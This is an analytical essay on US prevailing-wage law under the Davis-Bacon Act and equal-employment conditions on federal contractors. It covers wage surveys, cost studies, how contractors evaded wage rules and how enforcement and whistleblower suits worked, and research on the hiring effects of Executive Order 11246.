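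The 30% rule remains in force in late 2026, but other parts of the 2023 regulation do not. *Texas judge vacates 3 Biden-era Davis-Bacon provisions* (Phillips, 2026) reported that a federal judge had struck down three of them on 24 June in a case brought by AGC. Two had extended coverage to certain off-site suppliers and to delivery drivers who spent more than a trivial amount of time on site. The third had made the wage clauses binding even where an agency mistakenly left them out of a contract. In one case, such an omission had delayed workers' back pay by eight years.

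The Department had agreed not to oppose that judgment. But it has since told another Texas court that it plans no further rulemaking to repeal or revise the regulation, according to *Trump Administration Unfortunately Continues to Defend Biden-Era Davis-Bacon Rule* (Construction Executive, 2026), a statement by the rival association Associated Builders and Contractors (ABC). ABC is asking that court to set aside much more of the regulation and wants the survey rules of the 1980s restored. The court had paused the case, but Morse reported on 29 September in *Davis-Bacon Rule Fight Resumes In Texas* (2026) that the court would now rule on both sides' motions.

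### Bad data and old rates

The formula produces accurate rates only if the survey data are accurate. In 1995 a congressional committee heard allegations that the Department had set rates for Oklahoma City using fraudulent wage data submitted to it. GAO's *Davis-Bacon Act* (1996) found that the Department had only just begun checking forms from third parties and was not checking those from employers. A low-wage firm could gain from an official rate that was too low, and a union firm could gain from one high enough to remove its rivals' advantage.

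The Department's inspector general audited a selection of the data in 1997 and found many inaccuracies but no evidence of fraud. Under pressure from Congress, the Department hired accountants to compare survey forms with payrolls. In the first nine areas completed, the accountants found wage errors in about 70% of the forms they reviewed, and the errors averaged 76 cents an hour. Because the accountants saw only a small share of the forms, officials estimated that correcting the mistakes would change the final rates by about 10 cents.

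Contractors on private projects could refuse to show their payrolls during the checks, and 27% of the contractors selected for a visit did not or could not provide everything the accountants needed. The Department treated their figures as correct. GAO thought it more reasonable to suspect them, since a firm that had sent in false data would be the least likely to welcome an auditor. The Department could have demanded records from firms on federal projects but did not, for fear that they would stop answering surveys. When a contractor and a union disagreed, regional staff took the contractor's word. The accountants sometimes entered fringe benefits as zero because the contractor had no record of them, even though a union agreement covered the workers.

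The accountants also took an average of 211 days to produce a preliminary report on an area. One audit cost about $40,000, but the Department used none of the audited wages, mostly because it took the rates straight from union agreements. Meanwhile the published rates were getting older, and in 1996 their average age was seven years. If local pay rises by 3% a year, a rate set at $30 seven years ago should be almost $37, so a contractor can comply fully while paying well below the going wage.

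GAO recommended targeting the forms most likely to affect a rate instead of taking every tenth one. A second report that year, GAO's *Davis-Bacon Act* (1999), described trials of a redesigned survey and of data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Problems remained in 2011, when GAO's *Methodological Changes Needed to Improve Wage Survey* found that more than a quarter of the final rates in the surveys it sampled rested on six or fewer workers, so few that one firm's reply can decide the rate. A 2019 audit by the inspector general again found out-of-date rates.

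Critics blame the choice of the Wage and Hour Division to run the surveys. The Office of Senator Mike Lee describes it as an enforcement body with no expertise in calculating wages, and cites 832 errors that the inspector general found among 49 contractors. That count is hard to interpret without the number of entries checked, but the complaint is consistent with three decades of audits. The 2023 regulation tries to limit the effects of poor survey data by letting the Department adopt state and local rates in some circumstances and by raising older non-union rates in line with a national index of employment costs, though neither change makes the original survey more accurate. A contractor or union that thinks a rate is wrong can appeal within the Department, but the courts will examine only whether the Department followed the proper procedure.

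### What the evidence shows about cost and wages

GAO made the best-known case against the law in a 1979 report, *The Davis-Bacon Act Should Be Repealed*. GAO argued that the Department had failed for nearly fifty years to produce accurate rates and might never do so, and that the Act added several hundred million dollars a year to construction and administrative costs. In a sample of 30 projects, GAO found 12 where the required wages exceeded what it judged to be the true local rate, which raised the cost of those projects by an average of 3.4%. GAO acknowledged that the sample was too small to support a reliable national figure. The 3.4% also measures the cost of setting rates too high, which better surveys could in principle correct without repeal.

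In *Modifying the Davis-Bacon Act* (1983), the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, put the Act's effect at 3.7% of federal construction costs. *The Effect of the Davis-Bacon Act on Construction Costs in Rural Areas* (Fraundorf, Farrell and Mason, 1984) gave a much larger estimate. It found that federal buildings in rural areas cost about 26% more than private ones, after allowing for differences such as size and type.

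That result is hard to attribute to wages alone. If labour makes up a quarter of a building's cost, wages would have to double to raise the total by 25%. Federal buildings probably differ from private ones in ways the study could not fully measure, including specifications, paperwork and how long the owner expects them to last.

State laws allow a cleaner comparison, because many states have prevailing-wage laws for state-funded work and nine repealed theirs between 1979 and 1988. *Prevailing Wage Laws and Construction Labor Markets* (Kessler and Katz, 2001) compares how construction workers' pay changed relative to that of other manual workers in states that repealed their laws and states that kept them. After repeal, construction workers' relative pay fell by about 2% to 4%. Union members lost considerably more, as their advantage over non-union workers shrank, and the pay gap between black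 and other construction workers narrowed. The narrowing of the racial gap fits the view that the laws mainly benefited a unionised workforce in which black workers were under-represented, though it cannot establish what Congress intended in 1931.

The fall of 2% to 4% is an average across all construction workers, most of whom were probably not on state-funded projects at the time, so pay on the covered projects may have fallen by more. If the laws covered a fifth of the work and pay elsewhere did not change, a 3% average fall would mean a 15% fall on the covered projects. The study did not measure what governments saved.

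Studies disagree about whether prevailing wage rules raise construction costs. Azari-Rad, Philips and Prus (2003), in *State Prevailing Wage Laws and School Construction Costs*, looked at bids for thousands of new schools and found no statistically significant difference between states with and without such laws, after controlling for the schools' features and economic conditions. Duncan (2015) compared federally funded highway resurfacing jobs in Colorado, to which Davis-Bacon applied, with similar state-funded jobs that had no wage rule, and also found no significant difference. By contrast, Dunn, Quigley and Rosenthal (2005), in *The Effects of Prevailing Wage Requirements on the Cost of Low-Income Housing*, studied 205 subsidised housing projects in California and estimated that the requirement raised costs by between 9% and 37%, depending on the statistical method.

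Some of this disagreement arises because the rule requires larger raises on some projects than on others. A highway contractor that already pays union rates does not have to change anything. Builders of low-cost housing are more likely to employ non-union workers, so a schedule based on union pay may require them to raise wages substantially. An average across all construction would hide this difference.

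The studies also disagree about how contractors respond. A simple budget calculation multiplies the wage increase by labour's share of the cost, so a 10% rise on a 25% share adds 2.5% to the total. Defenders of the laws say that contractors facing higher wages hire workers with more skill, supervise them better and use more machinery, which offsets part of the added cost. An economist who commented on the 2023 regulation added that a higher required wage protects the benefits that pay for training and apprenticeships, which firms bidding on price would otherwise cut. The offset is plausible but unlikely to be complete everywhere, because if skilled crews always saved enough to cover their higher wages, contractors would hire them without a legal requirement.

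Choosing projects to compare is also difficult. Private buildings are a poor match for public ones, and states that keep wage laws tend to have stronger unions and higher construction costs anyway. Controlling for these differences helps, but it can also remove part of the law's effect if the law is one reason unions are strong. Most studies also use winning bids, and later changes to the contract may raise the price above a low bid.

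"No significant difference" often means that the study could not detect one. A study that estimates an effect of 1%, plus or minus five percentage points, is consistent with anything from savings of 4% to extra costs of 6%. That range includes the Congressional Budget Office's figure of 3.7%, which would come to about $8 billion a year on the $217 billion now covered.

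## How American contractors evaded wage rules and how the rules were enforced

From the early years of the Davis-Bacon Act, some contractors evaded the required wage. The crudest method was the kickback, in which a contractor paid each worker the full rate on payday and then demanded part of it back, as the contractor at the Belfast barracks had done in 1895. With so many building workers unemployed in the Depression, few men could risk refusing.

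Congress responded with the Copeland Act of 1934, which made it a crime to use force, intimidation or the threat of dismissal to make a worker on a federally funded building project give up part of his pay. The crime now carries up to five years in prison. The Act also led to a rule that contractors must file a weekly statement of the wages they had paid. This gave officials a record to check, and a contractor who lied on it could be prosecuted even without proof that he had threatened his workers.

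Kickbacks persisted. In 2017 the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit news organisation, reported on air-conditioning installers who worked on a project partly financed by the federal housing department. Their employer, Igloo HVAC, gave them paycheques at the required $50.70 an hour. The Department of Labor alleged that Igloo then forced them to cash the cheques and return about half the money. The payroll records sent to the housing department did not show any repayments. Igloo settled the case and paid five workers more than $80,000 in back wages. A spokesman for the housing department said that it reviewed payrolls but could not always verify them.

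### Who checks, and with what powers

Since 1950, the Department of Labor and the agency paying for the building have shared the work of enforcement. The Department sets the wage rates, writes the regulations and coordinates enforcement, while the agency has day-to-day responsibility. According to the Department's enforcement guide, the agency must put the wage clauses and the rate schedule into the contract, review payrolls, interview workers and investigate when necessary. The Department can also investigate on its own initiative. The agency is well placed to enforce the rules because it often has staff on site every day, but a purchasing office has little incentive to look for breaches.

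The main document is the certified payroll, a weekly pay record with a signed statement that it is true. It lists each worker's job classification, hourly rate, daily hours, deductions and net pay. The main contractor submits the payrolls for everyone on the project, including subcontractors' employees. It must keep the underlying records for at least three years after the work ends and let officials interview workers on site during working hours.

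An agency that suspects an underpayment can withhold enough of the contract money to cover it, and must do so if the Department asks. If too little money remains on that contract, the government can take the rest from the company's other federal contracts, including those with different agencies. Workers are paid from this money before the contractor's creditors in bankruptcy, and before the agency recovers the cost of hiring someone else to finish the job. The main contractor is also liable for any wages its subcontractors fail to pay, even if it did not know about the underpayment.

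Withholding secures the money but may not get it to the workers quickly. A contractor who disputes the findings can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge and then appeal to a review board, and the government holds the money until the appeals are over.

The Department can also debar a firm for three years, together with its responsible officers and any other firms in which they have an interest. The guide's examples of grounds for debarment include falsified payrolls, repeated violations and kickbacks "of wages or back wages". A kickback of back wages occurs when a contractor makes up a shortfall after an investigation and then takes the money back from the workers. A firm can be debarred even if it pays what it owes. Debarment works only if contracting officers recognise the firm when it next bids. GAO noted in 2021 that its study of service contracts the year before had found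 that the government's list did not always give debarred contractors a unique identifier, which could make them hard to spot.

### Ways to hide an underpayment

Suppose an electrician works 40 hours in a week at a required rate of $40 an hour, including benefits. The contractor owes $1,600 but wants to spend only $1,000. The table shows six ways the contractor could account for the missing $600.

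| Method | Entry on the certified payroll | Evidence that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Kickback | 40 hours at $40 | The worker's account of payday |
| Unrecorded hours | 25 hours at $40 | Time sheets, or the memories of other workers |
| Misclassification | 40 hours as a labourer at $25 | A description of the tasks and tools |
| Sham apprenticeship | 40 hours as an apprentice at $25 | The apprenticeship register |
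| Invented benefits | 40 hours at $25, plus $15 an hour paid into a benefit plan | The plan's own records |
| Worker left off the payroll | None | A headcount on site |

If $25 is the correct rate for labourers and apprentices, a clerk who compared these payrolls with the wage schedule would find nothing wrong. Some methods do leave a pattern, and the guide advises investigators to look for an unusually high number of labourers or apprentices. But most of the evidence has to come from the workers, so the guide recommends interviewing them privately, away from the site if they are afraid, and tracing former employees, who are usually more willing to talk.

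Misclassification is hard to prove because a job title doesn't show what work someone did. The guide warns that it is not enough for a worker to state only that he was a carpenter, since investigators need to know what he built and with which tools. One large dispute involved the renovation of the headquarters of the General Services Administration, the agency that manages federal buildings. According to the Center for Public Integrity, 127 workers who removed asbestos there complained to the Department in 2011. They had earned $15.84 an hour as general labourers. Investigators concluded that they were skilled labourers and should have received $25.47 an hour, including benefits. The asbestos subcontractor also had 13 direct employees on the job, whose pay was close to the higher rate. It maintained that it had paid everyone properly, and appealed.

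The 127 workers were at the bottom of a chain of four companies. The general contractor had hired a subcontractor, which hired the asbestos firm. The asbestos firm got the workers from a staffing company, which employed them but did not set their pay. The first three companies contested the charges. The staffing company was not part of the investigation, and reporters could not reach it. Six years after the complaint, the workers were still waiting for the $640,694 the Department said they were owed, or about $5,000 each. Because the general contractor was liable, they had a solvent company to claim from, but they had to wait for the appeals to end.

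Other contractors recorded fewer hours than their employees had worked, so that the pay seemed to match the required rate, and some left workers off the payroll. Underpaid overtime carries a small extra charge under a separate federal law. In the guide's example, a worker does a total of 15 hours of overtime over two days without the extra half-rate, and the contractor owes the government $31 for each day. If the worker's basic rate is $30, the missing overtime pay is $225, and the contractor owes $287 in all. This is 1.28 times the underpayment, so it would deter a contractor only if the contractor expected investigators to catch it at least 78% of the time.

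Contractors may pay apprentices less than the full rate only if each one is registered in an approved programme and the ratio of apprentices to qualified workers stays within a set limit. Investigators check the ratio daily, because a weekly average would let a contractor use too many apprentices early in the week and offset them with extra qualified workers later. In 1977 GAO found deficiencies in apprentice certification on both of the Californian naval projects described below. Missing certificates are weak evidence of fraud, because an employer may have neglected the paperwork for a genuine apprentice.

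Contractors can also underpay benefits. They can meet the benefits part of the wage in cash or by paying into a pension or health plan, and a worker is less likely to notice a missing pension contribution than missing cash. The guide tells investigators to ask for records of the contributions and evidence that the tax authorities have approved the plan.

Finally, the contract may omit the wage clause, either by mistake or because the agency decided that the Act did not apply. The contractor then has no need to hide low wages. The 2023 rule against such omissions, which the Texas court has since struck down, also required the government to compensate the main contractor for the extra labour cost.

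### What the inspections found

Some of the weakest enforcement was on military bases, where the government was the direct customer. GAO's *Administration and Enforcement of Davis-Bacon Act* (1977) examined the conversion of a warehouse at a naval station in Stockton, California. Payrolls arrived late, and navy staff did not interview workers. GAO found several underpayments, along with misclassified workers and unusual deductions from pay. A month later, GAO published a second review under the same title, about $2.4 million sailors' quarters at the Miramar air station. The office in charge did not insist on timely payrolls or review them. It held too few interviews, and its daily site reports were generally inaccurate. The staff responsible for enforcing the wage rules at both bases lacked adequate training.

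Two projects are too few to show how common these failures were, but GAO found some of the same weaknesses more than forty years later at the Army Corps of Engineers, which had committed over $11 billion to domestic construction contracts in 2019. For its 2021 report, GAO looked closely at four of the Corps' 38 district offices. One aimed to review every payroll. Another aimed to review about 20%, in the order they arrived, so a contractor there could expect four out of five of its payrolls to go unread, and the method did not single out riskier firms. In three of the four districts, officials relied on contractors' own records for some facts about the site, such as how many workers were there and in which trades. Checking payrolls against those records would do little to catch a contractor who left workers off both.

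The Corps reported an average of 179 investigations a year between 2015 and 2019 and never recommended debarment. Over those five years it penalised 150 main contractors and 835 subcontractors, most of whom corrected the violations, for example by paying workers what they owed. Officials in all four districts said that contractors usually fixed problems promptly when told of them, and that withholding money was a major tool. This is good evidence that withholding recovers wages once someone has noticed an underpayment, but weaker evidence that it deters underpayment, because a firm that can expect to correct its payroll and carry on working risks little by underpaying. GAO recommended clearer instructions on choosing and reviewing payrolls and on recording site inspections, and the Defense Department generally agreed.

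The Department of Labor's own staff is small for its task. Ruckelshaus (2008), in *Labor's Wage War*, reports 788 wage investigators nationwide in 2004, 14% fewer than in 1975. The Center for Public Integrity counted 929 in mid-2017, with at least 14 laws to enforce. Investigators found 12,567 Davis-Bacon violations in the 2016 fiscal year and recovered $20.5 million, compared with an average of $26.5 million over the previous five years. A typical case took about 250 days.

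Few of these cases cost the contractor more than the wages it already owed. In 2016 the Department assessed damages in fewer than 1% of the cases where it found Davis-Bacon violations, and contractors paid penalties in fewer than 2%. "The penalty for robbing the bank is to give the money back," said John Monroe, who checked building sites for a union-funded foundation. Under Chang and Ehrlich's formula, no number of inspectors can make cheating unprofitable if contractors who are caught have to pay only the wages they owed.

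The fear of losing future contracts might have made up for this, but agencies often did not know that a contractor had broken the rules. About 70% of the businesses caught in 2016 did not appear in the databases federal agencies use to check contractors' records. Agencies spent more than $425 million the following fiscal year on contractors the Department had found in violation in 2016.

### Why the cases do not give a rate of evasion

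Enforcement figures cannot show what share of contractors cheat, because investigators do not choose cases at random. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 contractors underpay their workers, and that complaints lead to investigations of 10% of those firms and 1% of the honest ones. Investigators would then open 28 cases and find violations in 20 of them. The true share of cheats is 20%, but the violators found would make up 71% of the firms investigated and 2% of all contractors.

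The number of violators found can also change when behaviour does not. If workers in the example became more afraid of losing their jobs and complained half as often, the number would fall from 20 to 10, which would look like an improvement. Staffing has a similar effect. The Department's wage division added nearly 300 investigators in the first two years of the Obama administration, and it recovered more than twice as much in back wages in 2011 as in 2010. Underpayment is unlikely to have doubled in a year. The Corps' figures are also hard to interpret. Its Southwestern division penalised 559 subcontractors over the period and its Mississippi Valley division only six. Contractors in the Southwest may have behaved worse, or officials there may have looked harder.

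Monroe told the Center that he had found wage theft at every site he had visited. That may well be true, but his foundation exists to look for violations, so those sites are unlikely to be typical.

The Department has become less dependent on complaints. Ruckelshaus reports that complaints accounted for 74% of its wage enforcement in 2004. Fine (2018) reports in *New Approaches to Enforcing Labor Standards* that by the 2015 fiscal year the Department was choosing 46% of its investigations itself, mostly in industries where it expected violations. Targeting those industries is a sensible use of inspectors, but it does not produce a representative sample either.

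Fine cites a study for the Department which estimated that between 3.5% and 6.5% of employees in California and New York earned less than the general minimum wage in 2014. Violations of prevailing wage rules are harder to estimate from what workers report, because a worker may not know that federal money is paying for the building or which classification applies to his job. Auditing a random sample of projects and interviewing the workers on each would be more reliable.

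### Lawsuits by workers and whistleblowers

Private lawsuits could make up for the shortage of inspectors, but workers on Davis-Bacon projects usually cannot sue for their wages. The leading case is *Universities Research Association v. Coutu*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1981. The association ran Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago, for the federal government. Stanley Coutu, who worked there, claimed that he and others had done construction work and should have received prevailing wages. The government had decided that the contract was not for construction and had left out the wage clause.

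The Court held unanimously that the Act gave Coutu no right to sue for back wages under such a contract. The 1935 amendment was meant to let bidders know their labour costs in advance, and the Court reasoned that they could not do so if judges could later decide that the Act applied. This was a fair concern, but the ruling left workers dependent on the agency that had omitted the clause. The Court did not decide whether workers could sue when a contract did contain the clause, but most lower courts have since said that they cannot. Under the general minimum wage and overtime law, by contrast, workers can sue for double the unpaid wages and recover their lawyers' fees.

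The False Claims Act avoids this problem because it penalises contractors for falsifying payrolls, and the whistleblower who sues need not be one of the underpaid workers. The workers have no claim to the proceeds, so a successful suit may deter other contractors without recovering anyone's unpaid wages.

*Wall v. Circle C Constr., LLC*, decided by the Sixth Circuit federal appeals court in 2016, tested how large those damages could be. Circle C had built 42 warehouses at the Fort Campbell army base. Over seven years, its electrical subcontractor had paid two electricians $9,916 less than the required wages, which made some of Circle C's compliance statements false. Brian Wall, an employee of the subcontractor, sued in January 2007, and the government joined the case that October.

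By this stage, the only dispute was how much Circle C owed. According to *Sixth Circuit Adds Further Uncertainty to the Question of Limits*, a commentary by Constantine Cannon, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, the government argued that the underpayment had tainted all the subcontractor's work and made it "valueless". The trial court agreed and tripled the full amount the government had paid for that electrical work, bringing the total to $777,895. It then subtracted $15,000 that the subcontractor had already paid in a settlement and awarded about $763,000.

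The appeals court rejected this. The government had bargained for buildings and for the payment of certain wages, and it got the buildings and the payment of most of the wages. The judges pointed out that "in all of these warehouses, the government turns on the lights every day". The government's loss was therefore the missing $9,916 in wages. Tripling that gave $29,748, and subtracting the $15,000 left $14,748.

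A year later, in *Wall v. Circle C Construction, LLC* (2017), the Sixth Circuit held that the firm was also entitled to recover the legal costs of defending itself against an excessive demand. The government had originally asked for $1.66 million. Circle C, a family-owned business, had paid its lawyers $468,704.

### How the measure of damages changes deterrence

The table applies the deterrence formula to each measure of damages in the Circle C case, before subtracting the $15,000 settlement.

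| Measure | Amount | Multiple of the underpayment | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back wages alone | $9,916 | 1 | 100% |
| Three times the underpayment | $29,748 | 3 | 33% |
| Three times the price of the electrical work | $777,895 | 78 | 1.3% |
| The government's original demand | $1.66 million | 167 | 0.6% |

On these figures, cheating remains profitable under the appeals court's measure unless investigators or insiders expose about a third of it. The government's approach would deter a contractor even at the 1.4% annual risk of detection that Stansbury used for fast food. But while the appeals court's measure rises with the amount taken, the government's sum depended on the size of the subcontract and would have been the same if the electricians had lost $100 or $100,000. That leaves the government's approach open to Stigler's objection to harsh penalties for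 small offences.

It also leaves an insider with little reason to sue. When the government joins a case, the whistleblower normally receives between 15% and 25% of the recovery. On $763,000 that would be at least $114,000, but on $14,748 it is at most about $3,700, which is little for nearly a decade of litigation and the risk to a career. The government also has less reason to pursue a small underpayment, especially if it may have to pay the contractor's lawyers.

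The Act already provides a middle course by adding a fixed penalty for each violation to the triple damages. When these warehouses were built, the penalty was between $5,500 and $11,000. If a court counted each weekly payroll separately, a year of false payrolls would cost the contractor at least $286,000 in penalties, even if the underpayment was only a few thousand dollars. The total would then depend on how many false payrolls the contractor signed rather than on the value of the whole building.

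The Third Circuit's *International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers v. Farfield Co* (2021) shows how expensive a wage case can still become. The union's Local 98 accused Farfield, a contractor on a Philadelphia rail project, of making false payroll statements. The trial court found that the firm had deliberately misclassified skilled electrical work, according to *With Infrastructure Investments, Whistleblowers Needed to Combat Potential Wage Theft*, an article by TAF, a group that supports whistleblowers. The government declined to join the case, so the union pursued it alone. The union won a judgment of $1,055,321 and received 30% of it, with the rest going to the government. Farfield also had to pay $1.43 million for the union's legal fees and costs, which brought its total bill to about $2.5 million, excluding its own lawyers' fees.

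The appeals court upheld the judgment and found that the violations were not minor or insubstantial. The finding mattered because a false statement breaks the Act only if it is material, meaning important enough to affect the decision to pay. The court also applied a 2009 amendment to work already finished by then, as Arnold & Porter's *Bringing Home the (Davis) Bacon* (2021) explains. Under the earlier law, the union might have had to show that Farfield intended the false statements to influence the federal government itself, not just its customer, a local transit authority spending federal money.

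A court has more to triple when the underpayment is larger, and fixed penalties can add a great deal, so the larger sum in Farfield does not mean that the two appeals courts disagreed about damages. Farfield also had to pay the union's lawyers for twelve years of litigation, and a contractor that expects such fees faces a much greater threat than the judgment alone. Both cases depended on a required wage against which the courts could measure the loss. If a contractor skips a safety test and nothing goes wrong, it is much less clear what a court should triple.

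### Monitors with interests of their own

Local 98 succeeded partly because electricians can recognise electrical work. An agency clerk who reads "labourer" on a payroll has no reason to doubt it, but someone who knows the trade may see at once that labourers would not do that job. Other groups try to use this kind of knowledge more routinely.

In construction, unions and employers who pay union rates jointly fund "fair contracting" foundations. Ruckelshaus describes the one in Massachusetts, which began in 1992 and had a staff of six. It used its access to certified payrolls and its contacts in immigrant communities to find underpaid workers, most of them at non-union firms. It then gathered evidence for the state agencies and tracked their investigations. Certified payrolls are more useful to a foundation like this than in a government file, because the foundation can ask the workers whether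 the entries are true.

A similar fund for cleaners in California collected between one and five cents for every hour that contributing firms' employees worked. It had seven staff for the whole state. The fund brought in the Department of Labor to investigate the wages of cleaners at Target shops, which led to a $1.9 million settlement. It also persuaded Target's cleaning contractor to accept continued monitoring, but Target then dropped the contractor, so the agreement no longer covered its shops. Following Weil's advice to act on the company at the top of the contracting chain would have avoided this, because an agreement with Target itself would still have applied after it changed contractors.

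Fine argues that workers' organisations can supply what a bigger inspection budget cannot buy, mainly trust and daily knowledge of the workplace. One of her examples is a 2011 safety inspection of a Pennsylvania warehouse that packed Hershey's sweets. For the first time, the federal safety agency let a lawyer from a guest workers' group and three of the foreign students who worked there accompany the inspectors. One of the students noticed that the packing lines were running far more slowly than usual, which a visitor could not have known. The agency later cited the firm that ran the warehouse for nine violations and proposed penalties of $283,000.

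Her other main example is a $2 billion rail line in Los Angeles with targets for hiring disadvantaged workers. The transit authority's monthly reports relied on figures from the contractors. A local organisation, the Los Angeles Black Worker Center, analysed the numbers over time and found a decline that a single inspection in November 2013 would have missed. Black workers' share of the workforce fell from 78% that month to 12% in May 2014. Contractors had apparently hired them to prepare the site but not for the longer jobs that followed.

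These cases are persuasive evidence of what workers notice, but weaker evidence that monitors raise compliance. Fine relied heavily on interviews with participants, and neither case compares similar sites with and without a monitor. Senior safety officials also told her that interviews away from the workplace were often more valuable than a joint inspection, since workers may not speak freely in front of managers.

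Most government agencies that Fine studied were wary of formal partnerships because they feared losing their reputation for neutrality. They had some reason to worry. A union gains if an investigation drives a non-union competitor out of public work, and in a case like Farfield it also receives almost a third of the money. A foundation that contributing employers help to govern has little reason to investigate those employers. Monitors therefore probably expose real violations but look for them mainly among their rivals.

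Self-interest is not a good reason to exclude monitors, because few people without a stake in the outcome would spend years examining a contractor's payrolls. Unlike a union that supplies data for a wage survey, a monitor who reports a violation must persuade an official or a judge before anything changes, and the contractor can respond to the evidence. The greater danger is that an agency with few inspectors lets monitors decide which sites it inspects. The agency could guard against this by choosing some sites at random, which would also begin to show how common evasion is, a figure that is still missing.

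## Equal-employment conditions on American contractors, 1941 to 2026

The United States has also used its contracts to influence whom firms hire. In June 1941 President Franklin Roosevelt issued Executive Order 8802, which told federal agencies to include in their defence contracts a clause forbidding discrimination on grounds of race, creed, colour or national origin. The trade unionist A. Philip Randolph had threatened to lead a march on Washington against the exclusion of black workers from arms factories. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, so Roosevelt did not need a vote in Congress, and a later president could withdraw the order without one. Roosevelt also set up a committee to hear complaints, but it could not fine anyone, and it closed in 1946.

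President Kennedy's 1961 order required contractors to "take affirmative action" to ensure that they treated applicants and employees without regard to race (Kurtulus 2015, *The Impact of Affirmative Action on the Employment of Minorities and Women*). President Johnson replaced it in September 1965 with Executive Order 11246, which lasted almost sixty years. A 1967 amendment added sex to the prohibited grounds for discrimination.

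### What contractors had to do

Contractors still had the basic duty not to discriminate, and they had to include the same clause in their subcontracts. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 had already outlawed discrimination by all but the smallest private firms, so this part of the order mainly added the threat of losing government business.

Firms with at least 50 employees and a contract worth $50,000 or more had to do much more, as Miller (2017) describes in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*. Each firm had to write an affirmative action plan for each of its establishments (separate workplaces) and update it every year. The plan compared the share of minorities and women in each group of jobs with their share of the qualified people the firm could reasonably recruit. Where the firm fell short, it had to set numerical goals with a timetable and make a "good faith" effort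 to meet them. It also had to keep records of applicants, hires, promotions and dismissals.

Suppose a factory employs 200 machinists, of whom 10 are black, and black workers make up 12% of the qualified machinists in the area. Its plan would treat 24 black machinists as proportionate, so it is 14 short. If a tenth of its machinists leave each year, black and white alike, and 12% of their replacements are black, the factory will still be about eight short after five years. Any effect of the order was therefore likely to be gradual.

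The duty applied to every workplace the firm owned, including those that did no work on the contract. This was even broader than the British resolution of 1946. But the standard was much vaguer than a wage schedule. The rules did not define "local" or "qualified" precisely, so a firm's own analysis largely determined how much it had to change.

### Reviews without a complaint

At first 13 contracting agencies enforced the order, some much more thoroughly than others. In 1978 the Carter administration moved enforcement to a single office in the Department of Labor, the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs. This avoided the conflict of interest that purchasing agencies have under Davis-Bacon.

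The office could choose an establishment to review without waiting for a complaint. It asked for the establishment's plan and personnel records and examined them off site. If officers suspected a violation, they could visit the site. They settled minor breaches with a letter of commitment and serious ones with a negotiated "conciliation agreement", which sometimes included back pay. In 2004 the office collected $34.5 million for more than 9,000 workers, an average of less than $4,000 each.

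That year it carried out 6,529 reviews, a high number for the period, but they covered only about 1% of the establishments subject to the order.

The office rarely used debarment. Leonard (1984), in *The Impact of Affirmative Action on Employment*, counted at least 27,000 reviews between 1973 and 1981 and only 26 debarments. By 2001 the total had reached 43 companies, according to Miller, although more than 500,000 had held government contracts since 1972. About half of the 43 had refused to write a plan or hand over personnel data. The government later reinstated about 60% of them, typically after nine or ten months.

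Reviewers also chose their targets poorly. The contractor establishments they reviewed in the late 1970s averaged 745 workers, compared with 239 at those they did not review, and already had a higher share of non-white workers. Each review of a large workplace covered more jobs, but the focus on size drew attention away from the firms that had changed least.

With so few reviews and such mild consequences, the deterrence model predicts that most firms would have done very little. Kurtulus cites survey evidence that contractors feared litigation and debarment, so they may have overestimated the risk. Many may also have complied simply because the contract required it.

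### The effect on hiring

Leonard compared the workforces of 68,690 establishments, with more than 16 million employees, in 1974 and 1980. After allowing for size, growth, industry, region and initial workforce, he found that black men's share of employment rose by 0.82 percentage points more at contractors than elsewhere. It rose by roughly another percentage point at contractor establishments that had been reviewed. Since these accounted for 17.4% of contractors' employment, the programme's total effect was about one percentage point over six years, equal to 14% of black men's initial share. The corresponding gains were 11% for black women and 2% for white women. In later work, Leonard found no effect on black employment in the 1980s.

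Kurtulus followed more than 100,000 firms between 1973 and 2003 and measured how their workforces changed when they gained or lost contractor status, allowing for trends in their industry and region. Becoming a contractor raised the shares of black women and black men by about 0.04 percentage points each, or eight more black workers in total at a firm with 10,000 employees. The share of white women fell by 0.12 points, and Kurtulus detected no gain for Hispanic or Asian workers.

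The contractors' lead grew fastest in the 1970s and early 1980s. In 1973 black women's share was 0.05 points higher at contractors than at other firms, and by 1983 the gap was 0.24 points. It then fell below its 1973 level. Meanwhile, the Reagan administration had cut the compliance office's budget by about a fifth, and one review of the Los Alamos laboratory took five years instead of the expected 60 days. Weaker enforcement is a plausible reason for the decline, but the method may also have understated the effect.

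For example, a firm's workforce might be 10% black before its contract, 11% during it and 12% afterwards. If the periods before and after are equally long, the average without a contract is also 11%. A comparison of contract years with other years would then show no effect, even if the contract had caused the whole increase. This problem grows over time as more former contractors join the comparison group.

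Miller avoided this problem by measuring each establishment's changes from the year it first became a contractor. Using annual workforce reports from 1978 to 2004, he concentrated on 36,030 establishments that gained contractor status and later lost it, and compared them with others that never had it. Before the first contract, the black share of the workforce followed the same trend in both groups. Five years after the first contract, it had risen by 0.88 percentage points more at the contractors than at the other establishments, equivalent to nearly 90 workers in a firm of 10,000.

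The share rose by about another 0.8 points in the five years after the establishments stopped being contractors. In his main estimate, the annual increase slowed from 0.32 points to 0.17, so the duty probably had an effect while it lasted. But nothing suggests that the establishments went back to their old hiring patterns, and the increase did not slow in a smaller group that he could observe in every year.

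Miller's explanation is that the order led firms to invest in better ways of judging applicants, such as trained recruiters, job tests and links with schools. An employer that has relied on its workers to recommend people they know may be poor at assessing anyone else. Once it has paid for a better method, the employer has little reason to abandon it. Other research found that contractors used more of these methods than similar firms without government contracts. But the evidence is only suggestive, and Miller could not rule out other explanations, such as black employees recommending black friends or managers losing some of their prejudices.

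### How far the studies can be trusted

The flat trend before the first contract is good evidence against the possibility that firms already hiring more black workers sought contracts because compliance would cost them less. Leonard likewise found that the establishments most likely to be contractors in 1980 had started with more white men.

The hope of winning another contract does not seem to explain why firms continued their efforts after losing one. A firm that had gone four years without a contract had only about an 8% chance of holding one the next year, yet black employment at such firms was still rising. The increase was also about the same whether or not they later won another contract.

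A contract can change a workforce in other ways, such as by expanding some kinds of jobs more than others, but Miller found similar results within occupations. Establishments tended to grow when they gained contracts and shrink when they lost them, but the black share rose in both periods, so growth alone cannot explain the result.

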